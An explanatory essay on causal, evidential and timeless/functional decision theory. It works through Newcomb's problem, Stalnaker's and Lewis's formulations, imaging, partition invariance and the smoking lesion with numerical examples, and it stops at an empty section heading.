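# Causal, evidential and timeless decision theory as ways of maximising expected utility, and the objections they share

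## Expected utility and three readings of "if I do this"

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person) should choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. The standard answer is to maximise expected utility. For each act, the agent rates each possible outcome by how much it wants that outcome, multiplies each rating by the probability of the outcome if the agent does the act, and adds up the products. It then picks the act with the highest total.

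Philosophers who accept this recipe disagree about what "if it does the act" means, and their disagreement has produced three theories. Richard Jeffrey set out evidential decision theory (EDT) in 1965. Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis developed causal decision theory (CDT) in the 1970s and early 1980s, after the discovery of cases where EDT seemed to go wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory (TDT) in 2010, and he and Nate Soares published its successor, functional decision theory (FDT), in 2017. A separate dispute is about whether to rank risky acts by an average at all. People easily confuse the two disputes because both are called objections to expected utility.

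### Acts, states and outcomes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to bring an umbrella. Her acts are the things she can do, which are taking it or leaving it. The states are the facts outside her control that affect the result, in this case whether it rains. The outcomes are what she ends up with and cares about for its own sake. With a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome, her problem looks like this.

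| | It rains (probability 0.6) | It stays dry (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

The probabilities are degrees of belief, so the walker is 60% confident of rain. The same calculation would work with objective chances, but a person has to act on what she believes, and most decision theorists interpret the probabilities as degrees of belief. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it.

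### What utility measures

Suppose the utilities had been 2 for wet, 4 for encumbered and 8 for free. The order of the outcomes is the same as before, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. Utilities must therefore record how far apart the outcomes are as well as their order.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to measure those distances with lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from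 Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. That puts Bangkok at 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or at 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, and only the relative sizes of the gaps are meaningful.

The same test explains why the walker's answer changed. With utilities of 0, 5 and 10, carrying the umbrella is as good to her as leaving it behind with a 1/2 chance of staying dry. With utilities of 2, 4 and 8, a 1/3 chance is enough to make the two equally good. Her actual chance is 0.4, so carrying the umbrella is better on the first set of utilities and leaving it behind is better on the second.

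This way of measuring utility assumes that the traveller values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived this from conditions on her preferences. The Allais choices, discussed later, cast doubt on one of those conditions.

Utility in this sense measures preference, not an amount of money or of anything else the agent may want. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli considered a lottery ticket that gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. He argued that a rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it and a poor man cannot, because each further ducat matters less to someone who already has many. Suppose a man's utility is the square root of his wealth. Someone whose whole fortune is 9,000 ducats has a utility of about 95 if he keeps it and an expected utility of about 71 if he buys the ticket. Someone with a million ducats has a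 utility of 1,000 if he declines and an expected utility of about 1,000.5 if he buys. The first man therefore maximises expected utility by declining the ticket, and the second by buying it.

Some writers use "utility" more loosely. According to the introductory essay *Expected Utility Maximization*, philosophers often measure value in lives saved, dollars or well-being. *Against Expected Utility*, an online essay that attacks the whole approach, considers someone who wants to save as many lives as possible and uses the number of lives saved as the utility in the formula.

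The choice of usage matters when someone turns down a gamble. Suppose a rescuer can either save ten people for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 2,000, and she prefers to save the ten. The gamble saves twenty people on average, so if utility is the number of lives saved, maximising expected utility requires her to gamble. On the stricter usage, she has not yet broken any rule, because her preference may only show that the improvement from saving nobody to saving 2,000 is, to her, less than a hundred times the improvement from saving nobody to saving ten. Her refusal then counts against equating utility with lives saved, and we would need a further argument to count it against averaging utilities.

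### The student's exam

Carrying an umbrella has no effect on the weather, so the walker can use the same probability of rain for both acts. Some decisions need a different probability for each act. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student deciding whether to study for an exam reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a version of this problem with invented numbers.

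| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | no fun: 1 (probability 0.9) | no fun: −8 (probability 0.1) |
| Don't study | fun: 5 (probability 0.2) | fun: −2 (probability 0.8) |

Not studying is better in both columns, by 4 if the student passes and by 6 if he fails. Decision theorists say that one act *dominates* another if it does better in every state. If the student used the same probability of passing for both rows, not studying would have the higher expected utility whatever that probability was. At 0.5, for instance, the expected utility is 1.5 for not studying and −3.5 for studying.

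But the probability of passing is 0.9 if he studies and 0.2 if he does not. Studying therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so he should study. His argument went wrong because he treated passing as a fixed fact, when it depends on what he does.

Everyone in the debate agrees that this student is mistaken, but they disagree about what "depends" means, and each side accuses the other of a similar mistake.

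### One formula, three readings

A general formula has to let the probabilities vary with the act. Write P_A(O) for the probability of outcome O on the supposition that the agent does A, and u(O) for the utility of O. Then

EU(A) = the sum, over all outcomes O, of P_A(O) × u(O).

Evidential, causal and timeless decision theorists all accept this formula and tell the agent to choose an act that maximises EU(A). They differ only in how they define P_A.

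In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) writes the expected utility formula with a placeholder, cr(w : a), where the probability should go. Here w is a way the world might be and a is an act. Replacing the placeholder with the agent's degree of belief in w conditional on a gives evidential expected utility, while replacing it with her degree of belief that w would come about if she were to do a gives causal expected utility. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) likewise treat their own theory as one more interpretation of a shared formula. They borrow a remark from the philosopher James Joyce, that rival decision theories are "disagreeing about the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated".

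Three sentences about Lee Harvey Oswald and President Kennedy give a feel for the readings.

Evidential decision theorists take P_A(O) to be the probability of O given the news that the agent does A, which is the probability of A and O together divided by the probability of A. The matching sentence is "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did." A historian who learned that Oswald was innocent would still believe that somebody shot Kennedy, and would conclude that it was someone else.

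Causal decision theorists take P_A(O) to be the probability that O would follow if the agent did A. They read this "if" as we read the one in "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, nobody else would have." In *Causal decision theories*, Yudkowsky describes assessing such a sentence by keeping the world as it was up to the moment of Oswald's decision, changing only that decision, and letting events run forward from there. Anyone who thinks that Oswald acted alone will conclude that Kennedy would have survived the day.

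Timeless decision theorists take P_A(O) to be the probability of O on the supposition that the computation which produces the agent's choice outputs A, wherever that computation runs and wherever somebody predicts it. The corresponding sentence is something like "If Oswald's way of deciding had led to not shooting, Kennedy would have lived longer." If Oswald acted alone, this hardly differs from the causal sentence. But suppose an exact duplicate of him had stood at another window, gone through the same reasoning and fired too. If only Oswald's act is changed, the duplicate still shoots Kennedy, whereas if their shared reasoning leads to not shooting, neither of them fires.

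Philosophers usually credit Ernest Adams with the contrast between "didn't" and "hadn't". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, the pair he used in 1970 was about whether Kennedy "is" or "would be" alive today, but both pairs show much the same difference between the two kinds of "if".

An example from Yudkowsky and Soares applies this difference to a choice. A sensible woman can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we learn that she took the $1, we should suspect that she had a good reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000. If we instead keep her surroundings as they are and suppose that she had taken the $1, she would have been $99 worse off.

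The theories can also disagree about the student's exam. Suppose his figures of 0.9 and 0.2 come from past results, and he attributes most of the gap to talent. Talented students enjoy studying, so they do more of it, and most of them would pass without it. He can't tell whether he is one of them. He thinks studying would raise his own chance of passing only from 0.5 to 0.6. An evidential decision theorist still uses 0.9 and 0.2, because those are the probabilities of a pass given the news that he studies or doesn't, and so advises him to study. A causal decision theorist uses the same utilities and averages them in the same way, but with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−8) = −2.6, and not studying has 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1.5, so the causal decision theorist advises him not to study.

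Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the theories agree whenever events correlate with the agent's act only because the act causes them, which is true of most everyday choices. The cases where the theories disagree all contain some other source of correlation, such as a hidden common cause, a predictor or a copy of the agent.

### Two places to object

One can object to the formula's advice by disputing P_A, arguing that the agent asked the wrong question about how outcomes are related to her act. Such an objection may refute one of the theories without refuting the others.

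Or she can accept the probabilities but object to the averaging rule, which ranks acts by the mean of their utilities. A very cautious student might instead compare acts by their worst outcomes. The worst result of studying is −8 and the worst result of not studying is −2, so he would not study, whether the probability of passing is 0.9 or 0.6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four major challenges to the theory: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. None of them depends on how one reads "if I do this". The complaint in *Against Expected Utility*, that gains and losses cancel out only over a great many bets, does not depend on it either, so if it succeeds, it applies to evidential, causal and timeless decision theory alike.

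The first five of the nine cases, from Newcomb's problem to a bomb in plain view, concern objections to the choice of P_A. The last four, starting with a bet that someone can take once or a thousand times, concern objections to the averaging.

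## Newcomb's problem: how causal decision theory computes expected utility

In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle that he credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A woman faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box, which philosophers call one-boxing, or take both, which they call two-boxing. Yesterday a predictor with an excellent record forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. She knows all this, and also that nothing she does now can change what the box contains.

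| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick's point was that two respectable principles conflict here. Taking both boxes dominates, because it leaves her $1,000 better off in either column. But suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and that her utilities are proportional to dollars. If she uses the probabilities of the box's contents given the news of her own choice, as evidential decision theorists recommend, she gets:

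- one-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

One-boxing has a much higher expected utility, and this would still be true if the predictor were far less accurate. If he is right with probability q, one-boxing has an expected utility of 1,000,000q and two-boxing has 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q. The first is larger whenever q is above 0.5005. This threshold is barely above chance because the hidden prize is a thousand times the visible one.

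The student with the exam was wrong to rely on dominance. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* draws the usual lesson that the states in a decision table must be independent of the acts. An evidential decision theorist thinks the two-boxer repeats the student's mistake, since the contents of the box are statistically dependent on her choice. A causal decision theorist replies that studying helps cause a pass, while taking one box does nothing to bring about a million dollars.

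### Holding the contents fixed

Let p be the woman's probability, before she chooses, that the opaque box is full. A causal decision theorist uses the same p for both acts, because neither act affects the contents. One-boxing has an expected utility of 1,000,000p, and two-boxing has 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which is 1,000,000p + 1,000. Two-boxing is better by 1,000 for every value of p.

The online essay *Can you control the past?* works this out for p = 1%, where one-boxing has an expected payoff of $10,000 and two-boxing has $11,000. Someone who knows that she will take both boxes, and who trusts the predictor's record, should set p at 1%. Two-boxing is then worth $11,000 on both the causal and the evidential calculation, but one-boxing, which she will not do, is worth $10,000 on the causal calculation and $990,000 on the evidential one.

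The essay also points out an ambiguity in the causal calculation. If someone starts with p = 50% and then sees that she is about to take both boxes, she has learned something about their contents, and it is unclear whether she should lower p and recalculate. This does not matter in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing has the higher causal expected utility at every p, but it does matter in Death in Damascus, a later case.

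### Stalnaker's conditionals

"Hold p fixed" is an instruction for one problem, and a theory needs a general rule. In 1968 Robert Stalnaker had proposed that a sentence of the form "if A were so, C would be so" is true when C holds in the nearest possible world where A holds, which is roughly the world that differs least from our own. In a letter to David Lewis in 1972, he suggested computing expected utility from the probabilities of sentences like these. If we write A > S for "if the agent did A, S would be the case", the rule is

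EU(A) = the sum, over all states S, of P(A > S) × u(A and S).

If the woman in fact takes both boxes, the nearest world where she takes only one has the same past as ours, so the prediction and the contents of the box are also the same. "If she took one box, the box would be full" is therefore true when the box is full and false when it is empty, so its probability is p. The same reasoning gives p for "if she took both, the box would be full". So Stalnaker's rule gives the causal figures above, and maximising expected utility no longer conflicts with dominance.

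Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea and published it in 1978, distinguishing two quantities that earlier writers had treated as one. V, calculated from conditional probabilities, measures how welcome the news of an act would be. U, calculated from the probabilities of Stalnaker's conditionals, measures how effective the act is at getting the agent what she wants. Gibbard and Harper held that U is the genuine expected utility and that the woman should take both boxes, even though her friends would be delighted to hear that she had taken only one.

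### Why the two probabilities differ

Stalnaker's rule and Jeffrey's can recommend different acts only if the probability of "if A, then S" can differ from the probability of S given A. Many people would expect these probabilities to be equal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a coin of unknown bias to show that the two probabilities can differ. Suppose the coin is equally likely to have a 90% or a 10% chance of landing heads on each toss. Heads on the first toss is then strong evidence of heads on the second, and the conditional probability is 0.82. But the first toss has no influence on the second. If we hold the coin's actual bias fixed, the probability that the second toss would land heads if the first did is 0.5, the average of the two possible biases.

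Replacing "would" with another kind of "if" doesn't remove the mismatch, because Lewis proved in 1976 that, on modest assumptions, no conditional has a probability that always matches the conditional probability. His argument can be shown with Newcomb's problem. Suppose the woman thinks herself equally likely to take one box or two, so that her probability that the box is full is 0.5, while her probability that it is full given that she one-boxes is 0.99. Suppose also that the probability of the conditional "if she one-boxes, the box is full" matches the conditional probability whatever she believes, including after she learns something new.

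If she learned that the box is full, her probability that it is full given that she one-boxes would be 1, so the special conditional would also have probability 1. If she learned that it is empty, both probabilities would be 0. Her present probability for the conditional must be the average of these two values, weighted by how likely she thinks each discovery is. That gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, but it would have to be 0.99 to match her present probability that the box is full given that she one-boxes.

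The same steps show that, for any A and C, the special conditional must have the same probability as C alone. Its probability can therefore equal the probability of C given A only if A is no evidence about C. Philosophers call this a triviality result because the only beliefs that satisfy the condition are too simple for anyone to hold. So no reading of "if" on which conditionals state facts can turn Stalnaker's rule into Jeffrey's. Lewis's proof doesn't settle which of the two probabilities a chooser should use.

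### Coins that nobody tosses

Stalnaker's rule has its own difficulty, which Gallow illustrates in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* with a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Anyone who takes the bet loses either $99 or $100. But if nothing settles how the coin would land, we may have to count both "if you took the bet, you would lose $99" and "if you took the bet, you would lose $100" as false. Each then has probability zero, so Stalnaker's rule gives taking the bet an expected utility of zero, the same as refusing it.

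In 1980 Brian Skyrms avoided the problem by doing without conditionals. He divided the facts into those that the agent cannot influence and those that she may. Let K be a full description of the facts she cannot influence, and C a description of some that she may. First we work out how good the act would be for each K, with ordinary conditional probabilities for C. Then we average the results, weighting each by the probability of K:

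EU(A) = the sum, over all K, of P(K) × [the sum, over all C, of P(C given K and A) × u(C, K and A)].

For the bet, K includes the coin's fairness and C is how the coin lands. The bet's expected utility is 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × (−100) = −99.5, so Skyrms's agent keeps her money.

A fuller example is the student who thinks that exam results mostly reflect talent. He can influence his result but not his talent. Suppose half the students are talented. A talented student passes with probability 0.95 if he studies and 0.85 if he doesn't. For the other students, the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.15. With the utilities from the earlier table, studying has an expected utility of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−8) = 0.55 for a talented student. The same calculation gives the other entries.

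| | Talented | Not talented | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 0.55 | −5.75 | −2.6 |
| Don't study | 3.95 | −0.95 | 1.5 |

The last column reproduces the causal decision theorist's earlier figures. An evidential decision theorist can use the same four numbers in the middle of the table, but she lets the weights vary with the act. If 13 in 14 of those who study are talented, and 1 in 14 of those who don't, her averages are 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying, matching the earlier evidential figures. Set out this way, the two theories disagree only about whether the weights on facts the agent cannot affect may vary with the act.

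Lewis published a closely related version in 1981. His states are dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis is a full statement of how the things the agent cares about depend, and fail to depend, causally on what she does now. His rule is

EU(A) = the sum, over all dependency hypotheses K, of P(K) × u(K and A).

In Newcomb's problem, the agent considers two hypotheses about how her payoff depends causally on her choice. If the first is true, she will get $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,001,000 by taking both. If the second is true, she will get nothing by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both. If she gives the first hypothesis probability p and values money linearly, with one unit of utility per dollar, the expected utility is 1,000,000p for taking one box and 1,000,000p + 1,000 for taking both.

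Skyrms and Lewis both put causation into the description of the states, so they need only the agent's ordinary degrees of belief about which state she is in, not special causal probabilities. As Gallow explains, Lewis thought that a dependency hypothesis amounts to a list of conditionals about chances, such as "if I took the bet, the chance of heads would be one half". Such a conditional can be true even if nothing settles which way the coin would fall. Skyrms found everyday conditionals ambiguous and preferred to list causal factors directly instead. Gallow proves that their rules give the same expected utilities under certain technical conditions. The most important is that the agent has no inside information, such as from a crystal ball, about how chancy events will turn out.

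### Moving probability to the nearest world

James Joyce's 1999 version again uses a single probability function for each act, so it fits the formula with P_A(O) directly. He obtains the function by imaging, a technique Lewis introduced in 1976. To suppose that the agent does A, we move the probability of each world where she doesn't do A to the nearest worlds where she does. Our causal beliefs determine which worlds count as near.

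Newcomb's problem shows the contrast with ordinary conditional probability. Suppose again that the woman thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two, and that the predictor is 99% accurate.

| | Probability now | Given the news that she one-boxes | Imaged on one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| One box, empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Two boxes, full | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
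| Two boxes, empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

To find the probabilities given that you one-box, we delete the two-boxing worlds and scale up the rest in proportion. The box is then almost certainly full. To find the imaged probabilities, we move each two-boxing world's probability to the one-boxing world with the same contents. For example, the 0.495 from "two boxes, empty" goes to "one box, empty". Because the contents stay the same, the box is as likely to be full as it was before.

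Imaging can also handle the coin, because half the probability of a world where nobody takes the bet can move to a world where the bettor wins and the other half to one where he loses. Joyce and Howard Sobel, who built a similar theory, allowed for cases where nothing determines what the chances would have been. In those cases, Joyce requires only that the imaged probability lie between an upper and a lower limit.

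Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper assumed that there is a fact about what would happen if one acted. Lewis and Skyrms assumed only that there is a fact about what the chances would be, and the rules of Joyce and Sobel sometimes require neither assumption. Gallow shows that the rules coincide where the stronger assumptions hold. He was answering Brian Hedden, who argued in 2023 that a theory based on what would happen if one acted is a superior rival to causal decision theory. In Gallow's view, the founders of causal decision theory already held that theory.

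### Relabelling the states

The woman in Newcomb's problem could divide the possibilities by whether the prediction is right, instead of by whether the box is full.

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither row dominates when the columns are "right prediction" and "wrong prediction". Suppose she multiplies each payoff by the probability of its column, using the same probabilities for both acts, and puts the probability of a right prediction at 0.99. One-boxing then has an expected payoff of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. If she does the same with the columns "full" and "empty", two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. The formula therefore favours different acts depending on how the states are divided.

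A formula is *partition invariant* if it gives the same result however we divide up the states. Lewis saw that the simple formula is not partition invariant, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an extreme case in which each state consists of equally good worlds. A state of this kind, such as "I end up with $1,000,000", is worth the same to the woman whichever boxes she takes. The formula therefore gives every act the same expected utility, so she can't use it to choose between them.

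Lewis's remedy was to allow only dependency hypotheses as states. "The prediction is right" does not qualify, because its truth depends on what the agent does. If the predictor forecast one-boxing, the prediction is right if she takes one box and wrong if she takes both.

Stalnaker's rule gives the right result without this restriction. The probability that the prediction would be right if she took one box is the probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing, which is p. The probability that it would be right if she took both is 1 − p. One-boxing therefore has an expected utility of 1,000,000p, and two-boxing has 1,000(1 − p) + 1,001,000p, which is again 1,000,000p + 1,000.

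Sobel, Joyce and Paul Weirich each found more general repairs, which change how we value an outcome. Weirich asks how good the outcome of A would be if it is a fact that S, rather than how good it is that A and S are both true. Suppose it is a fact that the woman will end up with $1,000,000. Then she almost certainly takes one box from a pair worth $1,001,000, and taking both would bring her the extra $1,000. Two-boxing therefore keeps its advantage, even with the states for which the simple formula failed.

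### The one-boxers' winnings

Critics of two-boxing object that two-boxers end up with less money. If a hundred one-boxers and a hundred two-boxers play, the one-boxers win $990,000 on average and the two-boxers $11,000. The argument is named after the question Lewis imagined the winners asking, "Why ain'cha rich?" *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) discusses a recent version from Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. They argue that everyone can see in advance that one-boxing pays better on average, so causal decision theorists knowingly recommend the option that does worse. They conclude that it is rational to one-box.

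Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that the one-boxers were richer because it gave them a better pair of boxes. About 99 of the hundred two-boxers faced an empty box and would have gone home with nothing if they had left the $1,000 behind. About 99 of the one-boxers faced a full box and could have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes.

Some people think this reply fails if the predictor is certain to be right, because the choice is then between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Sobel disagreed, arguing that even though a one-boxer is certain to get $1,000,000, she would have got $1,000 more if she had taken both boxes.

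The reply becomes more awkward if, on the day before the prediction, the woman can turn herself into someone who will reliably one-box. Doing so would cause the predictor to fill the box, so causal decision theory itself recommends it. On the figures above, she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist can accept this by holding that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, although one-boxing is an irrational act. Someone who takes both boxes may have prepared badly, but taking both is still the best choice in the resulting circumstances. This position is consistent because a person can have good reason to make herself do something unreasonable later.

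Yudkowsky and Soares refuse to judge a choice separately from the way of choosing that the predictor responded to. They want to reserve the word "rational" for ways of deciding that our best theory endorses. If a causal decision theorist should, by her own theory, stop using it as soon as she can, they think she has found a flaw in the theory and that it is a poor candidate for the correct account of rational choice. Their own theory and its predecessor, timeless decision theory, recommend one-boxing. The causal reply does explain why the two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 made no mistake once the boxes were in front of her, but it assumes the separation that Yudkowsky and Soares reject.

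Weatherson raises a different difficulty for evidential decision theorists who rely on the argument, by describing a game in which they end up poorer. Only the player sees how a fair coin lands. She says "Up" or "Down", and a demon who hears her then guesses how the coin landed. The demon has already predicted her strategy, meaning what she will say if she sees heads and what she will say if she sees tails. If he can learn nothing about the coin from her word, or if he did not expect that word, he guesses at random. She receives the following amounts.

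| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, she says Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, she says Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, she says Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, she says Down | 0 | 44 |

If she sees heads, she should say Up on any theory. If she sees tails, the value of each answer depends on what the demon expects her to say on tails. If he expects Up, saying Up is worth 34 on average and saying Down is worth 22. If he expects Down, saying Up is worth 40 and saying Down is worth 44. An evidential decision theorist assumes that the demon has predicted her correctly, so she compares 34 with 44 and says Down. But her answer now reveals how the coin landed. She gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42.

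Causal decision theorists disagree about the choice on tails, since neither option is better against both predictions. Under the version of causal decision theory that Gallow proposed in 2020, the player compares 34 + 40 with 22 + 44 and says Up. She therefore says Up every time, the demon learns nothing, and she averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) ÷ 4 = 127. If higher average winnings show that a theory is right, this game favours Gallow's causal theory over evidential decision theory.

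If we reduce the prize of 400 to anything below 60, evidential decision theorists again win more on average, so Weatherson does not conclude that Gallow is right. Yet that prize is available only on heads, and the two theories disagree only about tails, so changing it gives neither side a reason to choose differently. He infers that average winnings measure which theory it would have been best to adopt at the outset. Evidential decision theorists judge each choice by what can still happen, so he concludes that they cannot coherently appeal to average winnings. He thinks his example makes it more likely that the same is true of everyone who judges choices that way, but he does not claim to have proved it.

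This criticism does not apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, because they set out to judge ways of choosing. A player who picked her whole strategy in advance would say Up every time when the prize is 400, and would switch to the other strategy when it falls below 60. Weatherson leaves open whether such a theory can use the argument, though he thinks there are other reasons to reject it. The one-boxers' winnings therefore support evidential decision theory less well than they support its newer competitors.

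### Actual value and free information

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites two recent positive arguments for causal decision theory. In 2022 Andrew Bacon defined the actual value of an act as, roughly, the good that would result if the agent did it. If the opaque box is full, the actual value of taking both is $1,001,000, whether or not the woman takes both. She doesn't know the actual value, but she can form an expectation of it, and Bacon showed that only causal decision theorists always maximise that expectation.

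The evidential value of an act can't be the expectation of any quantity that the facts fix in advance. Suppose the woman gives probability 0.5 to each of two views. On the first, she is 90% likely to one-box and the box is full if she does. On the second, she is 10% likely to one-box and the box is empty if she does. One-boxing has an evidential value of $1,000,000 on the first view and $0 on the second, so an expectation would be their average, $500,000. But one-boxing would be evidence for the first view, raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.9, so the evidential value is $900,000.

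How far this counts against evidential decision theory depends on Bacon's added premise that the expectation of actual value is the basic guide to action. He also starts from a form of Stalnaker's theory, which requires that there be a fact about what each act would bring about. An evidential decision theorist can accept his mathematics but reject the premise, because he defines actual value by what *would* result from an act, and she denies that what would result is the right question for a chooser to ask.

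The second argument is about the value of information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, on certain assumptions, free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Yet evidential decision theorists would sometimes pay to avoid it. Suppose the woman can peek into the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor has taken this into account. Once she sees the contents, her choice is no longer evidence about them, so she will take both boxes whatever she sees. She can therefore expect about $11,000 if she peeks and $990,000 if she doesn't. On the evidential calculation, she should pay a great deal to keep the box closed. A causal decision theorist will take both boxes anyway, so she loses nothing by looking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Nielsen showed in 2024 that only causal decision theory respects the value of information.

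Not everyone thinks that a decision theory must respect Good's conclusion. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls it "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions, beginning with a formula in which the probability of each state does not depend on the act. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that you should make your act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking first is rational only when it is a way of doing so. The woman who peeks will take both boxes whatever she sees, so by their standard she has no reason to look.

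Causal decision theorists can also have reason to refuse free information, when the decision to look is itself evidence about which option is better. Suppose a woman must choose between a red envelope and a blue one. A predictor who almost never errs has put $100 in the red envelope if he forecast that she would choose straight away, and in the blue one if he forecast that she would first read a note containing a weak hint. She is 90% sure that she will choose straight away, so she is about 90% sure that the money is in the red envelope. If she reads the note, she will conclude that he foresaw it and pick the blue envelope, whatever the hint. But reading does not move the money, so by her present causal probabilities the blue envelope has only about a 10% chance of containing it. She should therefore choose red at once, for an expected payoff of about $90, rather than read the note, for about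 $10. Any theorem that causal decision theorists should always accept free information must therefore rest on assumptions that rule out cases like this one.

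## The politician and the baby: when an act is only a sign

An act can be a sign of something it does not cause even without a predictor like the one in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that some politicians are born likeable, and that they win their elections while the others lose. Likeable politicians also tend to kiss babies, although the kisses win no votes. A supporter holds out a baby to a politician who doesn't know whether he is likeable. The baby looks about to be sick, and the politician has just put on a clean suit. Winning would add 100 to his utility, and kissing the baby reduces his utility by 1. He thinks he has a 50% chance of being likeable, but an 80% chance given that he kisses the baby and a 20% chance given that he doesn't.

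An evidential decision theorist uses the last two figures. Kissing has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 − 1 = 79 and not kissing has 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the politician should kiss the baby. A causal decision theorist uses 50% for both acts, because a kiss can't change how the politician was born. Kissing then has an expected utility of 49 and not kissing has 50, so he shouldn't kiss the baby.

Timeless decision theorists recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but here they side with causal decision theorists. The politician's likeability is not an output of his reasoning or a prediction of that output. It may have shaped how he reasons, but what he concludes does not affect how he was born, so the probability stays at 50% and the figures are again 49 and 50.

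In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe functional decision theory as holding fixed only the facts that don't depend on the agent's decision procedure, whereas causal decision theory holds fixed everything that doesn't depend on the act.

Replacing likeability with a rich donor shows the difference. Last week the donor worked through the politician's reasoning, and he rigged the election in the politician's favour if he predicted that the politician would kiss the baby. If the probabilities are the same as before, the evidential and causal figures don't change, but a timeless decision theorist now compares 79 with 20 and kisses the baby.

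### The smoking lesion

Philosophers usually discuss the politician's problem as the *smoking lesion*, in which smoking is harmless but a genetic lesion makes people likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Someone who enjoys smoking and fears cancer has to decide whether to smoke. By the simple evidential calculation, she should not smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Causal and timeless decision theorists advise her to smoke, since abstaining would deprive her of the pleasure without protecting her from cancer.

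Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, draws such a case as a graph, with one arrow from a gene to smoking, another from the gene to cancer, and none between smoking and cancer. In the version of causal decision theory that he uses, we represent a person's choice to smoke by deleting the arrow into smoking and setting smoking to "yes". This doesn't change her probability of having the gene. An evidential decision theorist leaves the arrow in place, and so treats her as a typical smoker.

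Keeping the suit clean is better by 1 for either type of politician, and smoking is better with or without the lesion, so a causal decision theorist can appeal to dominance in both cases. Pruss (2025) describes a variant without a dominant option. A terrible gene makes people likely to choose ice-cream flavour A, while people without it are likely to choose B. Everyone with the gene enjoys A and dislikes B, and everyone else has the opposite tastes. If you have a 3/4 chance of having the gene, causal decision theory recommends A, because you will probably enjoy it. Evidential decision theory recommends B, because choosing B is evidence that you don't have the gene.

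### Jeffrey's reasons for leaving causation out

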